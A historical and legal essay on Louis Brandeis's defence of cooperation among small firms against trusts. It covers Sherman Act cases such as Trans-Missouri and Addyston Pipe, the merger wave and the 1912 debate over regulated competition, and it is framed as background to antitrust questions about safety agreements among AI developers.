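# Brandeis, Small-Firm Cooperation and Safety Agreements Among AI Developers

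## The trust question and the law as it stood in 1911

Louis D. Brandeis (1856–1941) was an American lawyer who served on the U.S. Supreme Court from 1916 to 1939. He remains among the best-known opponents of big business in American history. He thought that very large companies were inefficient and that they deprived ordinary people of the experience of running their own affairs, which he believed democracy required. Yet he also defended agreements among competitors. He thought small firms should be free to share information about prices and output, and that manufacturers should be free to stop shops from discounting their goods. In *The Last Autonomist*, the economist Adelstein (2016) writes that Brandeis distinguished bigness from monopoly, and that he attacked bigness but tolerated monopoly where it helped small firms survive. This position needs explaining because most people who distrust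 powerful companies distrust price agreements for the same reason.

The trust question matters again because the companies that train the most capable AI models now ask to be allowed to coordinate with one another on safety. These companies are few, mostly very large, and in competition with one another. However good its purpose, an agreement among them falls under the same antitrust law as an agreement among coal dealers. Meanwhile, a movement named after Brandeis has become prominent in the campaign against technology giants such as Google and Amazon. Anyone who takes his side has to decide whether his defence of cooperation among small firms extends to large firms like those he fought.

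### Trusts, cartels and the Sherman Act

A cartel is an agreement among separate firms to limit competition among themselves, usually by fixing prices, restricting output or dividing up customers. Each firm keeps its own owners and can break the agreement or leave it. A trust, in the strict sense, puts the firms under one management. *US Antitrust Law and Policy in Historical Perspective* (Phillips Sawyer 2019) explains that the owners appoint trustees to run the businesses jointly and keep a right to dividends. In 1882 a lawyer for John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil set up the trust that became the model for others. From 1889 New Jersey let its corporations own shares in companies from other states, and the holding company replaced the trust, but people went on calling any dominant company a trust. A trade association is a body through which firms in one industry share information, set standards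 or act together. It may conceal a cartel, but it may also have nothing to do with prices.

Congress passed the Sherman Act in July 1890. The Act is short enough to fit in a footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Trans-Missouri Freight Association* (1897), the first cartel case to reach that court. Section 1 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce" among the states or with foreign nations. Section 2 makes it an offence to monopolize any part of that trade, or to attempt or conspire to do so. Each offence carried a fine of up to $5,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The government could also ask a court to stop the conduct, and anyone whose business had suffered from it could sue for three times the loss.

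Section 1 applies only when there are at least two parties, while section 2 can apply to a firm acting alone. Two companies that agree on a price have made a contract that a court can examine. If they merge, the same price becomes an internal decision of one company, and the government needs other grounds to object.

The word "every" was also a problem. A contract to sell a load of coal to one buyer restrains the seller from selling it to another, so the Act, read literally, could outlaw ordinary contracts. American courts developed two methods for handling this. Under the rule of reason, a judge looks at how an agreement affects competition before condemning it. Under the per se rule, certain agreements, above all price fixing, are illegal without that inquiry. Once the government has proved a price-fixing agreement, the defendants can't justify it by showing that their prices were fair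 or that their industry was in distress.

The government lost the first big test of the Sherman Act, a merger case. In *E. C. Knight* (1895), the American Sugar Refining Company had gained control of more than 90 percent of the country's sugar refining. The Supreme Court let the combination stand because the Act covered interstate commerce, and refining sugar was manufacture, which was left to the states to regulate. Charles Weston, a government antitrust lawyer, later dismissed the ruling as a judicial vagary in *The Application of the Sherman Act to "Integrated" and "Loose" Industrial Combinations*. But in the 1890s, *Did Antitrust Policy Cause the Great Merger Wave?* (Bittlingmayer, 1984) reports, law journals and several attorneys general read *Knight* to mean that merger was legal, even if price fixing might not be.

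### The railroads and the pipe makers

*Trans-Missouri* concerned eighteen railroads west of the Missouri River. Their association, formed in 1889, had a committee that set freight rates. A member that wanted to cut a rate had to give written notice at least five days before the monthly meeting. If the others voted against the cut, the member could still make it ten days later. The chairman investigated violations, which carried fines of up to $100. This was a mild cartel, and the railroads had a serious defence. They argued that a railroad, once built, is useless for anything else, so its owners will carry freight at any price that covers running expenses, and open competition ends in bankruptcy. They said their agreement was a reasonable answer to that problem, and that Congress had meant to ban only unreasonable restraints.

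Justice Rufus Peckham, writing for five of the nine justices, held that the statute banned every restraint of trade, because Congress had not limited it to "unreasonable" ones. He also objected to the trusts, though high prices were not his main concern. He allowed that a combination might lower prices, perhaps permanently, because one firm costs less to run than many. But the country could still lose by the ruin of "small dealers and worthy men" who had spent their lives in a trade. Peckham accepted that progress would ruin some people, as when railroads put stagecoach drivers out of work. He thought it "wholly different" when a combination of capital drove out small dealers to control a market and turned independent owners into servants who took orders from a corporation.

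Adelstein remarks that Brandeis might have used the same words, but they come from a ruling against a cartel. Peckham worried about independent owners being absorbed by giant firms, yet his rule worked against agreements that let firms stay separate. In October 1898 the U.S. Supreme Court condemned a second railroad association, in the *Joint Traffic* case, on much the same grounds.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to manufacturers in *Addyston Pipe and Steel Company v. United States* (1899), a case against six makers of cast-iron pipe in Ohio, Kentucky, Alabama and Tennessee. The record shows in unusual detail how a cartel works. The six gave each member certain "reserved" cities. Elsewhere, across some thirty-six states and territories, a member that made a sale paid a fixed bonus per ton into a common fund. This scheme failed to raise prices outside the reserved cities, so in June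 1895 the firms replaced it with a secret auction. A central board fixed the price of each job, and the member that offered the others the largest bonus won the right to take it. The losers then quoted the city higher prices at the public letting, so that the firms would appear to be competing.

St. Louis, for example, asked for bids on 2,800 tons of pipe in February 1896. The association had reserved the city for a firm in Bessemer, Alabama, and had set the price at $24 a ton. Two other members bid higher, as arranged, at $24.37 and $24.57. The Chattanooga foundry could have delivered the same pipe at a profit for $17 to $18, so St. Louis paid at least a third more than it needed to.

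The six pipe makers' defence resembles other arguments for cooperation among smaller firms. They said that they had no more than 30 percent of national capacity between them, that outside rivals had more than twice as much, and that they had only softened a competition that would have ruined them. Judge William Howard Taft, later president, rejected this defence in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel Co* (1898). Courts had long upheld "ancillary" restraints, which served some other lawful purpose. For example, a baker selling his bakehouse could promise not to compete with the buyer, and a judge could decide how much restraint the sale required. The pipe makers had no purpose except to restrain competition, so a judge had no such standard for their agreement. Taft wrote that judges who tried anyway to decide how much competition the public needed had "set sail on a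 sea of doubt".

Taft's argument is better than Peckham's because it justifies the strict rule without relying on one word in a statute. It also answers the objection that the six firms had only 30 percent of the national market. Pipe is heavy and was expensive to ship from the eastern foundries, so the six could charge the cities nearest to them anything up to the eastern price plus freight.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ruling in December 1899 but confined the order to interstate trade. It reasoned that the sugar combination, a single firm with nine-tenths of its industry, had not broken the law because it had directly controlled only manufacture. The six pipe makers had less than a third of their industry, but they had broken the law by agreeing on sales and deliveries across state lines.

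### The merger wave

In 1898 the trade paper *Iron Age* predicted that Taft's decision in the pipe case would drive businessmen to "actual consolidation". According to Bittlingmayer, mergers absorbed 69 manufacturing and mining firms in 1897, 303 in 1898 and 1,208 in 1899. The economic historian Lamoreaux (2019), in *The Problem of Bigness*, counts about 1,800 firms that disappeared into nearly 160 combinations of direct competitors in the merger wave of about 1895 to 1904. By a conservative estimate, a third of these combinations started with more than 70 percent of their market, and half with more than 40 percent. Creanza (2025), in *Factories of Ideas?*, puts the number of merging firms above 2,600 and the assets merged in 1899 at 12.5 percent of that year's national product.

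Bittlingmayer argues that the law was a main cause of the mergers. Cartels keep breaking down, but firms seeking monopoly profits may still prefer them to merging, because a merged company may be clumsier and costlier to run. If a cartel holds together half the time, its members do better to stay separate as long as the extra cost of merging exceeds half the monopoly gain. A ban on cartels then makes firms more likely to merge. The timing fits this argument, since mergers reached new highs within a quarter or two of *Trans-Missouri* and rose again when Taft's decision came out.

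Bittlingmayer also offers an explanation that is kinder to the cartels. Suppose three strangers want to go to the airport and each will pay $7. Two cabs turn up, each with room for two and each willing to make the trip for $6 in all. Both cabs ought to go, since the three riders value the journey at $21 and the two trips cost $12. But there are four seats for three riders, so the drivers undercut each other until the fare hits $3, where a full cab only just covers its $6 and one driver gives up. The remaining driver can now charge $7, which leaves a rider on the pavement and brings the other cab back, and the bidding starts again. No fare is stable. An agreement between the drivers would settle the matter, and so would a merger. Railroads and steel mills, with their heavy fixed costs, may have been in something like this position, which is roughly what the railroads had told Peckham. (It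 is harder to believe of the pipe makers, given what Chattanooga could have charged in St. Louis.)

Bittlingmayer himself points out evidence against the legal explanation. The federal government brought only seven cases against agreements among competitors from 1895 to 1899, when there were apparently hundreds of cartels, and Britain had a merger wave at about the same time, although a much smaller one. Lamoreaux does not list antitrust law among the causes when she summarizes her book, *The Great Merger Movement*. On her account, mass-production industries expanded very fast after 1887, the depression that began in 1893 left them with too much capacity, and the price wars that followed were too severe for ordinary collusion to contain. When share prices recovered, manufacturers merged to end the price wars. Creanza combines the two explanations, arguing that the depression created pressure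 to restrict output and the courts left merger as the only lawful way to do it. Phillips Sawyer likewise holds that the strict reading of the Act encouraged the concentration Peckham feared.

The combined account is the most believable, with the law as the smaller cause. Cartels were fragile before any court attacked them. The pipe makers' first scheme had failed on its own, and even before 1890 judges would not enforce such contracts, so a cartel had no legal remedy against a member that cheated. The Sherman Act made these unenforceable agreements a crime but left merged companies alone. That probably affected when firms merged and how many chose merger over trying another pool, but it is much less likely to have caused the whole merger wave.

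### Standard Oil

The first successful legal challenge to a merger of competitors came in 1904, when the Supreme Court dissolved Northern Securities, a holding company that had joined rival railroads. In 1911 the Court ruled on Standard Oil, the most famous trust. Standard's share of the petroleum industry had grown from about 4 percent to 90 percent during the 1870s. The price of refined oil fell from about 25 cents a gallon to less than 10 over the same years, so the public anger had little to do with prices. According to Lamoreaux, people objected to the secret railroad discounts Standard used to force rivals to sell out, and to the power its money gave it in politics. Rockefeller had tried cartels first, but he dismissed all such arrangements as "ropes of sand" after a refiners' pool collapsed in 1872.

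In *Standard Oil* (1911), Chief Justice Edward White, who had dissented in *Trans-Missouri*, won a majority for the reading he had wanted in that earlier case, that the Sherman Act forbids only unreasonable restraints. Size alone did not break the law, but a combination as large as Standard raised a presumption that its makers meant to monopolize, and evidence of their conduct could make that presumption conclusive. Weston finds that the decision rested on Standard's dominance of the industry and its evident intent to keep that dominance by shutting others out. The Court broke the company into thirty-four parts.

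On Lamoreaux's reading, the new rule left price agreements illegal per se, while a single large firm now received an inquiry into its purposes and methods. Weston likewise found that good intentions could not save a restraint in cases about agreements, but that intent was one of the main things that decided cases about merged companies. He doubted that logic could justify the difference. Also in 1911, in *Dr. Miles*, the Court refused to enforce a medicine maker's control over retail prices. Still, once White had read the word "unreasonable" into the law, it was possible to argue that some agreements short of price fixing should be examined before being condemned, and Brandeis did so as a justice in the *Chicago Board of Trade* case of 1918.

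Four positions developed in response to this state of the law. Brandeis proposed regulated competition, which would keep many independent firms in each market, forbid destructive tactics, and let the firms share information under public view. Supporters of regulated monopoly accepted very large firms as efficient and wanted a federal commission to supervise them. Opponents of all price agreements agree with Taft that rivals who fix prices harm the public, whatever their size or reasons. The neo-Brandeisians of the past decade want antitrust law to limit private power as well as prices, and to give weaker parties more freedom to act together.

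## Brandeis's case for cooperation among small firms

Brandeis made most of his case between 1911 and 1915, in magazine articles and in testimony to Congress, before he became a judge. His argument has four steps. First, a firm can grow past the size at which it works best. Second, a very large firm has power over other people whether or not it is efficient. Third, unlimited price war destroys small firms and leaves a monopoly. Fourth, small firms therefore need some of the knowledge and control that a large company has internally, and they can get these only through agreements with others. Brandeis had evidence for each step, but much more for some than for others.

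### The most efficient size

Brandeis wrote *Trusts and Efficiency* (1912) for *Collier's Weekly* to answer Theodore Roosevelt's new Progressive Party, whose leaders argued that the country would lose the savings of large-scale production if it broke up its monopolies. He agreed that a business could be too small to be efficient, but he held that every line of business has a "unit of greatest efficiency", the size beyond which the disadvantages of being big outweigh the advantages. This size varies by industry, by firm and over time, and only experience can show what it is. He attributed the limit to the people in charge. Good organization lets one person direct more than before, but a company's success still usually depends on what one person can manage. Adelstein credits Brandeis with anticipating the idea of bounded rationality, that people can take in and weigh only so much information.

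Most of the evidence came from Herbert Knox Smith, the federal Commissioner of Corporations, and from a House committee that had investigated the steel industry. The U.S. Steel Corporation bought out Andrew Carnegie in 1901 with securities then worth about $447 million. Smith, estimating generously, valued the tangible assets of Carnegie's company at $198 million. Brandeis called the difference a bribe to the world's most efficient steelmaker to stop making steel. Smith also found that Standard Oil's better refining saved it on average no more than a quarter of a cent a gallon, or half a cent at the very most.

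The tobacco figures are the strongest evidence. In 1908 the tobacco trust earned 4 percent on its assets in cigars, where it had about an eighth of the national business. Its smoking-tobacco subsidiaries, with three-quarters of their market, earned 103.5 percent. The same managers ran both with the same financial backing, so better management can't explain the gap. Brandeis also pointed out that trusts lost market share unless they kept buying competitors. U.S. Steel's share of steel ingots and castings fell from 65.7 percent in 1901 to 54.3 percent in 1910, and the share of national sugar output from the sugar trust's own refineries fell from 90 percent in 1892 to 42 percent twenty years later.

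These figures are strong evidence that the trusts' profits came from controlling markets and that efficiency did not require monopoly. They are much weaker evidence that big firms were inefficient. U.S. Steel may have lost market share because it kept prices high and let smaller rivals grow. *Origins of the FTC* (2003), a history of how Congress came to create the Federal Trade Commission, cites research finding that the company consistently tried to stabilize its industry even when it lost market share as a result. Brandeis also listed trusts whose share prices had fallen, such as the International Paper Company, whose common stock was at 10. But he complained in the same article that promoters had issued far more stock than their companies were worth. In one case, they had put seventeen tube mills worth $19 million into a company capitalized at $80 million. A low share price might therefore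 show only that the promoters had issued too much stock.

Carnegie is also a poor example for this argument, because his company was enormous. Smith thought that if Standard had never interfered with its rivals, the oil industry would have ended up with "a limited number of large oil concerns". Brandeis could fairly conclude that no industry needed a monopoly, which is all that *Trusts and Efficiency* strictly claims, but a preference for small firms needs other support.

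### Power over other people

In *The New Haven*, an article about the New England railroad of that name, Brandeis wrote that the evils of excessive bigness are "distinct from and additional to the evils of monopoly". A company can be too big without being a monopoly, and some of the problems with its size have nothing to do with its prices.

Some of this power affects other businesses. The House committee found that U.S. Steel's directors were also directors or executives of railroads that accounted for $10.4 billion of the roughly $18.4 billion invested in American railways. Railroads bought steel rails and carried the freight of U.S. Steel's competitors. Brandeis doubted that the company would have kept its share of the rail trade without these connections.

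Some of the harm falls on government. In *Brandeis on Democracy*, Strum (1995) describes how worried policyholders of the Equitable insurance company turned to Brandeis in 1905. He found that insurers had given large sums to Roosevelt's 1904 presidential campaign, including $48,702.50 from New York Life, and kept a secret fund to pay off state legislators.

Brandeis cared most about how bigness affected ordinary people. In *Competition That Kills* (*Harper's Weekly*, 1913), he described independent business owners giving way to huge corporations that had many employees and absentee owners and were controlled by financiers, and he called this "a grave danger to our democracy". According to Adelstein, he thought bigness cut owners off from responsibility for what their firms did and turned citizens into people who voted but otherwise only watched.

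Brandeis did not accept that big firms could escape this criticism by cooperating. J. P. Morgan's bank had told a congressional inquiry that "cooperation" among large banks simply followed from the need to handle large transactions. In *A Curse of Bigness* (1913), Brandeis dismissed the word as a euphemism. Although the banks were separate firms working together, like members of a trade association, he saw their arrangement only as a concentration of money.

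Cost figures can't settle this second step, because it rests on a judgment about what kind of life and government people should have. But Brandeis avoided the hardest question it raises, which is how much more the public should pay to keep small firms if large ones make things more cheaply. He wrote that the spread of giant corporations brought great social loss and "no economic gain", so he saw nothing to trade off. That answer depends on the first step, which is weakest on whether giant corporations brought economic gains.

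### How price war ends in monopoly

In *The Solution of the Trust Problem*, which appeared in *Harper's Weekly* a week before *Competition That Kills*, Brandeis asserted that one firm's greater efficiency never suppresses competition. He said competition ends either when firms agree to form a monopoly or when a strong firm uses "excesses of competition" to crush a rival. He listed the usual methods trusts used: selling at cut-throat prices, penalizing customers who also bought elsewhere, keeping competitors from getting raw materials, spying on them, obtaining secret railroad rebates, and trading under false names as a "fake independent".

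Price cutting was the most important of these. Suppose an oil company sells in fifty towns and a local dealer sells in one. The company can sell below cost in the dealer's town and cover the loss with its profits in the other forty-nine, while the dealer has no other town to make up his losses. Once he has sold out or closed, the company can raise its price again. Smith reported that Standard Oil had done much the same, cutting prices to its competitors' customers while keeping them higher elsewhere. The Supreme Court described a "plug war" and a "snuff war" by which the tobacco trust drove rivals out or made them join. Brandeis concluded that unlimited freedom to cut prices benefits the largest firm most.

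Brandeis was right that the trusts did these things, but the word "never" goes too far, and his own evidence on Carnegie contradicts it. To prove that U.S. Steel was formed to remove an efficient rival, he quoted a steelmakers' association official who said that without the merger Carnegie would by then have dominated the world's steel business. George Perkins, a U.S. Steel director, testified that Carnegie would have owned most of the American industry. Both men may have exaggerated, and Perkins had a merger to defend. But if they were even roughly right, a firm could take over an industry by making steel cheaply, and a law against spying and rebates would not have helped the small mills. Adelstein reports that after 1911 Brandeis gradually came to see why big firms had succeeded, and that this disappointed him.

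### Contracts as the small firm's substitute for size

*Competition That Kills* is about a narrower kind of price cutting. In *Dr. Miles* the Supreme Court had refused to let a manufacturer use contracts to make shops charge its retail price, and in 1913 it ruled five to four that a patent gave no power to fix retail prices either. Brandeis thought both manufacturers and regular shops suffered when a store sold a well-known dollar watch for 67 cents to draw in customers. More generally, he argued that the ban on these contracts affected large and small firms unequally.

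Brandeis noted that Standard Oil sold from its own tank wagons to shops and consumers all over the world, so it could hold its price wherever it liked without a contract. A village baker who sold directly to his customers could do the same. But most manufacturers had to sell through wholesalers and shops, and a small one could control the final price only if the shops agreed to it. A court that forbade such agreements therefore did considerable harm to the small manufacturer without affecting Standard. Brandeis asked whether the law should "discriminate against the lesser concerns which have not that power."

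He also predicted that the small manufacturers, unable to make contracts with independent shops, would join with existing chain stores or band together to start new ones, and that the independent shops would disappear faster. Bittlingmayer's explanation of the merger wave follows the same logic. Brandeis gave no examples of this having happened.

The argument also works better for some products than for others. Brandeis's two examples of a known article at a known price were the Ingersoll watch and "Five cents and the Uneeda Biscuits". The National Biscuit Company, a giant formed by merger in 1898, made the biscuits. A law allowing fixed retail prices would therefore have helped large makers of branded goods as well as small ones.

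Brandeis continued the campaign in January 1915, when he testified at the House hearings *To Prevent Discrimination in Prices and To Provide for Publicity of Prices* (1915). The hearings considered the Stevens bill, a bill to let makers of trademarked goods set their retail prices. The following year the Senate Judiciary Committee reprinted his testimony in *Nomination of Louis D. Brandeis* (1916), the record of its hearings on his appointment to the Supreme Court.

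### What a large firm knows

The fourth step in Brandeis's case is that independent firms should be able to pool information about their spending, output and stock. A company with twenty plants can compare these figures across its plants. The owner of a single plant has only his own books, and in the early twentieth century he could often learn little from them about what any one product cost.

Mehrotra (2011) describes Brandeis's views on cost accounting in a review of Gerald Berk's book *Louis D. Brandeis and the Making of Regulated Competition*. Brandeis had worked with engineers and cost accountants at the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, where he learned the importance of breaking down a firm's costs. Economists commonly held that an industry with high fixed costs must produce in high volume. Brandeis and his allies replied that this conclusion came partly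 from how firms kept their accounts.

Suppose a foundry has overheads of $1,100 a month and makes 1,000 plain castings and 100 special ones. If it spreads the overheads evenly, each casting carries $1, and the obvious way to lower that figure is to make more castings and cut prices to sell them. But if the special castings take up half of the foundry's machine time and supervision, each one really costs $5.50 in overheads and each plain one 55 cents. A foundry that doesn't know this will sell special castings at a loss, and better-informed rivals will have to match its prices or give up the work. An association that taught its members to keep proper accounts could stop such price wars without anyone agreeing on a price. It might also show some members that they could do well as small specialists.

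This answers part of the railroads' defence in *Trans-Missouri* that heavy fixed costs make open competition ruinous. Better information would help if some of the ruin comes from ignorance, but not where a railroad knows its costs exactly and still gains by carrying one more load at any price above running expenses.

According to Berk, Brandeis hoped that cartels could become cooperative trade associations. He persuaded the lawmakers who designed the Federal Trade Commission, and important officials in the new agency, to take the idea seriously. The commission later held trade practice conferences, where members of an industry discussed their methods, and circulated advice on measuring costs and comparing performance. Mehrotra finds Berk's account convincing on the whole, though he thinks it relies on an outdated picture of the populists and progressives whom Brandeis is supposed to have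 transcended. He also says that turning cartels into associations obscured the line between competition and monopoly. Judge Taft had adopted his strict rule to avoid that kind of uncertainty.

Other supporters of cooperation wanted to go further. Phillips, in *The Economics and Ideology of American Fair Trade*, describes a movement for a "new competition" that grew during these years. One of its main supporters, the American Fair Trade League, wanted looser antitrust laws so that firms could cooperate instead of consolidating. On Phillips's account, this experiment let trade associations determine prices and allocate markets, as the six pipe makers had done. In *Competition That Kills*, Brandeis defended the "voluntary regulation of competition by those engaged in business", a phrase broad enough to cover almost anything the League wanted. But his only example was a manufacturer fixing the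 retail price of its own product.

### What he allowed and what he refused

Brandeis did not want the law to limit size as such. He wrote in *Trusts and Efficiency* that under the Sherman Act, and under the bills then before Congress to strengthen it, a business could "grow as large as it will or can". He had helped draft one of these bills for Senator Robert La Follette. It targeted firms that became large by combining with competitors in restraint of trade. Those who had combined would have to prove that the combination was reasonable, meaning consistent with the public welfare. If they controlled more than 30 percent of the country's business in their line, the combination would count as unreasonable unless they explained it.

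Others proposed different market-share thresholds. *Origins of the FTC* records that the Democrats' 1908 platform would have required corporations to register at 25 percent of a market and banned them at 50. Charles Van Hise, whom Roosevelt quoted with approval, would have set a presumption against any firm with 40 percent. Brandeis's figure was lower than Van Hise's, but it applied only to combinations. Adelstein finds it surprising that Brandeis, the great enemy of bigness, left the size of firms to fair competition, and attributes this to a mistaken inference from the limits of what managers can grasp. Brandeis expected oversized companies to fail once the law took away their unfair advantages.

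The pipe makers' share of national capacity was small enough to escape the presumption under the 30 percent rule in Brandeis's bill. The bill would have let them defend their agreement as reasonable, which Taft's rule did not. They would still have had to prove it, which would have been difficult after the sham bids in St. Louis.

Brandeis distinguished between an independent maker who fixes the price of his own product and a trust that fixes the price of a staple. The maker sets his price "at his peril", because customers can buy another brand and high profits will attract new competitors. A trust's customers have nowhere else to go and pay "under compulsion". This distinction is sound, but it limits his argument. If all the watchmakers agreed on a price, none of them would risk losing customers to the others, so the case for a single maker's retail price does not justify a common price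 among rivals. Brandeis did not draw that conclusion in *Competition That Kills*, and according to *Origins of the FTC* he shared, to some extent, Roosevelt's admiration for German cartels.

He was much clearer in rejecting private monopoly under government supervision. If an industry needed a monopoly, he thought, the people should own it. He also opposed having a commission set industrial prices. The Benton Institute, in *Brandeis, Competition, and Sectorial Regulation*, quotes him on the "radical difference" between this and fixing rates for transportation and similar public services. He was willing to regulate public services. Strum describes the plan Brandeis devised for Boston's gas company, which could raise its dividend by one percentage point each time it cut the price of gas by five cents.

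Brandeis also thought it was not enough to divide a trust on paper. When the courts broke up Standard Oil and the tobacco trust in 1911, each shareholder received shares in all the new companies, and *Origins of the FTC* notes that this common ownership at least delayed real competition. Brandeis told a Senate committee that year that it was wrong to leave "these rich breakers of the laws of God and of man" with everything they had gained.

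### The conditions

Brandeis's writings and his work with the Federal Trade Commission suggest six conditions for deciding when competitors may cooperate. He stated some of them, but others have to be inferred, and he never published a single test.

1. The members remain independent businesses. He stated this for manufacturers, since he defended only the "independent producer" in a trade open to competition. For trade associations it is an inference, though a safe one, because the purpose of cooperation was to keep firms from merging.

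2. The arrangement is public. This is inferred. He praised shops that post one price for everyone, because customers and competitors can then compare and criticize it, and he condemned spying and trading under false names. He did not say in these articles that agreements among rivals must be published.

3. Nobody is coerced. He stated this about as plainly as he stated anything. He wanted definite laws against the methods that trusts used to crush rivals, and his defence of fixed retail prices depends on dealers and customers being free to refuse.

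4. The members do not dominate their market. He stated this too, with a figure of 30 percent, above which those who had combined would need a good explanation.

5. The agreement has a purpose beyond raising the price. This is mostly inferred. He defended fixed retail prices as a way to protect a product's reputation and assure customers of its value, and his bill would have made those who combined show a benefit to the public. He did not make such a purpose a condition of every agreement.

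6. A public body supervises. He stated that a federal board or commission should supplement the courts, but he was writing about enforcing the law against trusts. Its role as supervisor of trade associations is an inference from what the Federal Trade Commission did under his influence. Fixed retail prices, as he described them in 1913, needed no supervisor except competition.

Brandeis stated the third and fourth conditions, on force and market share, most clearly. The case for openness and supervision depends more on inference, although people usually have those conditions in mind when they speak of regulated competition.

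### Two readings

Two readings can explain why Brandeis excused some agreements and condemned others. On the size reading, he excused cooperation because the firms involved were weak, and an agreement made the contest more equal by giving them something a large company already had. His question about "lesser concerns" and his contempt for what Morgan called cooperation among big banks support this reading. It also fits Adelstein's summary that Brandeis put up with monopoly when it served smallness.

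On the conduct reading, Brandeis excused cooperation because it was open and voluntary and a public body could oversee it. He refused to penalize mere size, and the offences he listed are things that firms do. Berk's account of Brandeis fits this reading, since Mehrotra describes Berk's Brandeis as using state power to prod big businesses into aligning their interests with those of consumers and regulators.

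The two readings lead to the same answer for a dozen small manufacturers who publish their cost figures. They lead to different answers for the pipe makers, who had less than a third of their industry but rigged its bids in secret. The pipe makers have at least the start of an excuse on the size reading but none on the conduct reading. The readings also differ, in the opposite direction, over a few very large firms that make an open agreement, let any member leave, and accept a public supervisor. Such firms meet the conditions that matter on the conduct reading, but they have no weakness to excuse them on the size reading.

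## The case for regulated monopoly and the 1912 election

In 1912 many progressives believed that the best arrangement for an industrial country was a few very large firms under a public supervisor. They agreed with Brandeis that the trusts had behaved badly, and often about which tactics the law should forbid. But they thought that breaking up large firms would waste something valuable, and that the smaller firms that replaced them would not last.

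### Why keep the large firms

The journalist Herbert Croly made the most general case for regulated monopoly in *The Promise of American Life* (1909). He wanted Congress to repeal the Sherman Act, which he thought protected weak competitors at the expense of efficient national companies, and he wanted a federal government strong enough to make those companies serve public purposes. Theodore Roosevelt called for similar federal control in *The New Nationalism* (1910), a speech he gave the year after he left the presidency. Charles Van Hise, president of the University of Wisconsin, made the economic case in *Concentration and Control* (1912). Regulated monopoly also had a supporter from business in George Perkins, a former partner of J. P. Morgan who became executive chairman of Roosevelt's new Progressive Party in 1912.

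Roosevelt quoted Van Hise at length when he accepted the party's nomination that August, in an address reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Social Insurance Movement*. Van Hise argued that industry was concentrating all over the world, and that if Americans insisted on dividing theirs into units too small to be efficient, Germany, England and France would beat them in foreign markets. He also thought that unrestrained competition had become too destructive, and that small businessmen had to cooperate or go under, although the law made their cooperation a crime. Brandeis also thought small businessmen needed to cooperate, but Van Hise wanted the law to permit concentration as well, with a commission to control both.

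On efficiency, later history supports Van Hise more than Brandeis. Adelstein argues that Carnegie made steel on a huge scale because the equipment was so expensive that steel could not be made cheaply any other way. Carnegie built new plant when times were bad, cut costs ruthlessly and sold at whatever price the market offered. Firms in many other industries grew in the same way, and continued to do so for sixty years after 1911 under a law that banned unfair tactics. If Brandeis had been right about the limits of size, they should have shrunk. But Adelstein notes that even the most tightly organized industries left room for small independent firms, so the evidence favours large companies without showing that any industry needed a monopoly.

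Roosevelt's case against dissolution drew on the break-up of Standard Oil. Winerman (2003), in *The Origins of the FTC*, reports that the value of the company's stock rose 47 percent in the year after the break-up and nearly quadrupled within six years. Roosevelt complained that the wrongdoers had grown richer while consumers paid higher prices. He also expected the pieces of a divided trust to collude. He preferred to investigate a company, punish it if it did wrong, and put it under a receiver if it persisted, so that the business survived. Standard Oil was a weaker example than he suggested, because the same shareholders owned all the new companies. A break-up that also separated ownership might have worked better.

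### What Roosevelt's commission would have done

Roosevelt had already tried a milder form of supervision. In 1903 he got Congress to create the Bureau of Corporations, which Herbert Knox Smith later ran. The Bureau could compel firms to hand over information but could not give them orders. In 1912 Roosevelt proposed a national industrial commission with "complete power" over the large industrial companies in interstate trade. Its powers would resemble those of the Interstate Commerce Commission over railroads and the Comptroller of the Currency over national banks. The commissioners would have free access to each company's books, and could find out how it treated its employees and rivals and publicize its misconduct. They could also stop it from issuing inflated stock and punish predatory tactics, artificial price increases and artificial limits on output.

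In return, a company that volunteered for supervision would be safe from prosecution under the Sherman Act as long as it obeyed the commission in good faith. Any honest businessman could ask the commission in advance what he was allowed to do. A company that declined supervision or disobeyed the commission would face prosecution, and if it lost, the commission would make sure the break-up was complete.

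Roosevelt was less consistent about price control. In 1911 he was ready to let a commission control monopoly prices if necessary. He praised a German law that set output, maximum prices and labour conditions for a cartel of fifty-four potash firms. By October 1912 he said he did not want to provide for price orders at that point, perhaps because few people liked the idea, and that the commission would be too busy with other work. Yet that month he wrote to William Jennings Bryan that he could tolerate a company like U.S. Steel even as an absolute monopoly if it were properly regulated.

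In his August address, Roosevelt proposed "to penalize conduct and not size", which sounds like the conduct reading of Brandeis. But he also held that all very big business, even when honest, was dangerous enough to need thorough government control.

Roosevelt's own party disagreed about how much to rely on a commission. A proposed plank called for strengthening the Sherman Act to prohibit agreements to divide territory or limit output. It would also have banned selling below cost in some places while keeping prices up in others, and refusing to sell to customers who bought from rivals. Roosevelt rejected this list as "needless amplification". According to Winerman, the convention still heard it read aloud with the platform, but the text published in the press omitted it, and the party restored it in December, after the election. Several of the practices were also on Brandeis's list of the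 trusts' methods. Some of Roosevelt's supporters evidently wanted both his commission and Brandeis's prohibitions.

### How Brandeis supplied Wilson's answer

Woodrow Wilson, the Democratic candidate, had not always opposed the trusts. In 1905 he said that the country could not abolish them and had to "moralize" them. Even in his acceptance speech of August 7, 1912, he doubted that law could establish competition against a worldwide economic tendency. He proposed clear statutes, with penalties for individual executives who broke them.

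Wilson and Brandeis met for three hours on August 28 and then spoke to the press together. In his speeches afterwards, Wilson used Brandeis's terms and some of his examples to contrast regulating competition with regulating monopoly. They met again on September 27, and later that day Wilson (1912) telegraphed from Hartford to ask for "the actual measures by which competition can be effectively regulated". He thought the Democrats could answer Roosevelt better if they were more explicit. In his letter of September 30, Brandeis wrote that enforcing the Sherman Act and regulating competition required an administrative board with broad powers, but Wilson changed "We need" to "We probably need".

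Brandeis set out the measures publicly the following year in *The Solution of the Trust Problem*. He wanted Congress to list the forbidden practices, give the courts better means of breaking up trusts and compensating their victims, and add a federal board. He called the choice one between "industrial liberty and industrial absolutism". He had drawn the contrast less sharply in January 1913, when he wrote that either policy would need a board with fairly broad powers and that the only fundamental difference was the economic policy the board would enforce.

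Wilson never fully shared Brandeis's dislike of size. In the campaign speeches collected in *Woodrow Wilson's Progressive Program* (1912), he said he was perfectly willing for big companies to beat any competitor by fair means. He was much more suspicious of experts than Brandeis was, and he feared a commission that would "play providence". In *The New Freedom*, he called the Progressives' trust plank "very long, but very tolerant", and he thought it condemned monopoly only in words.

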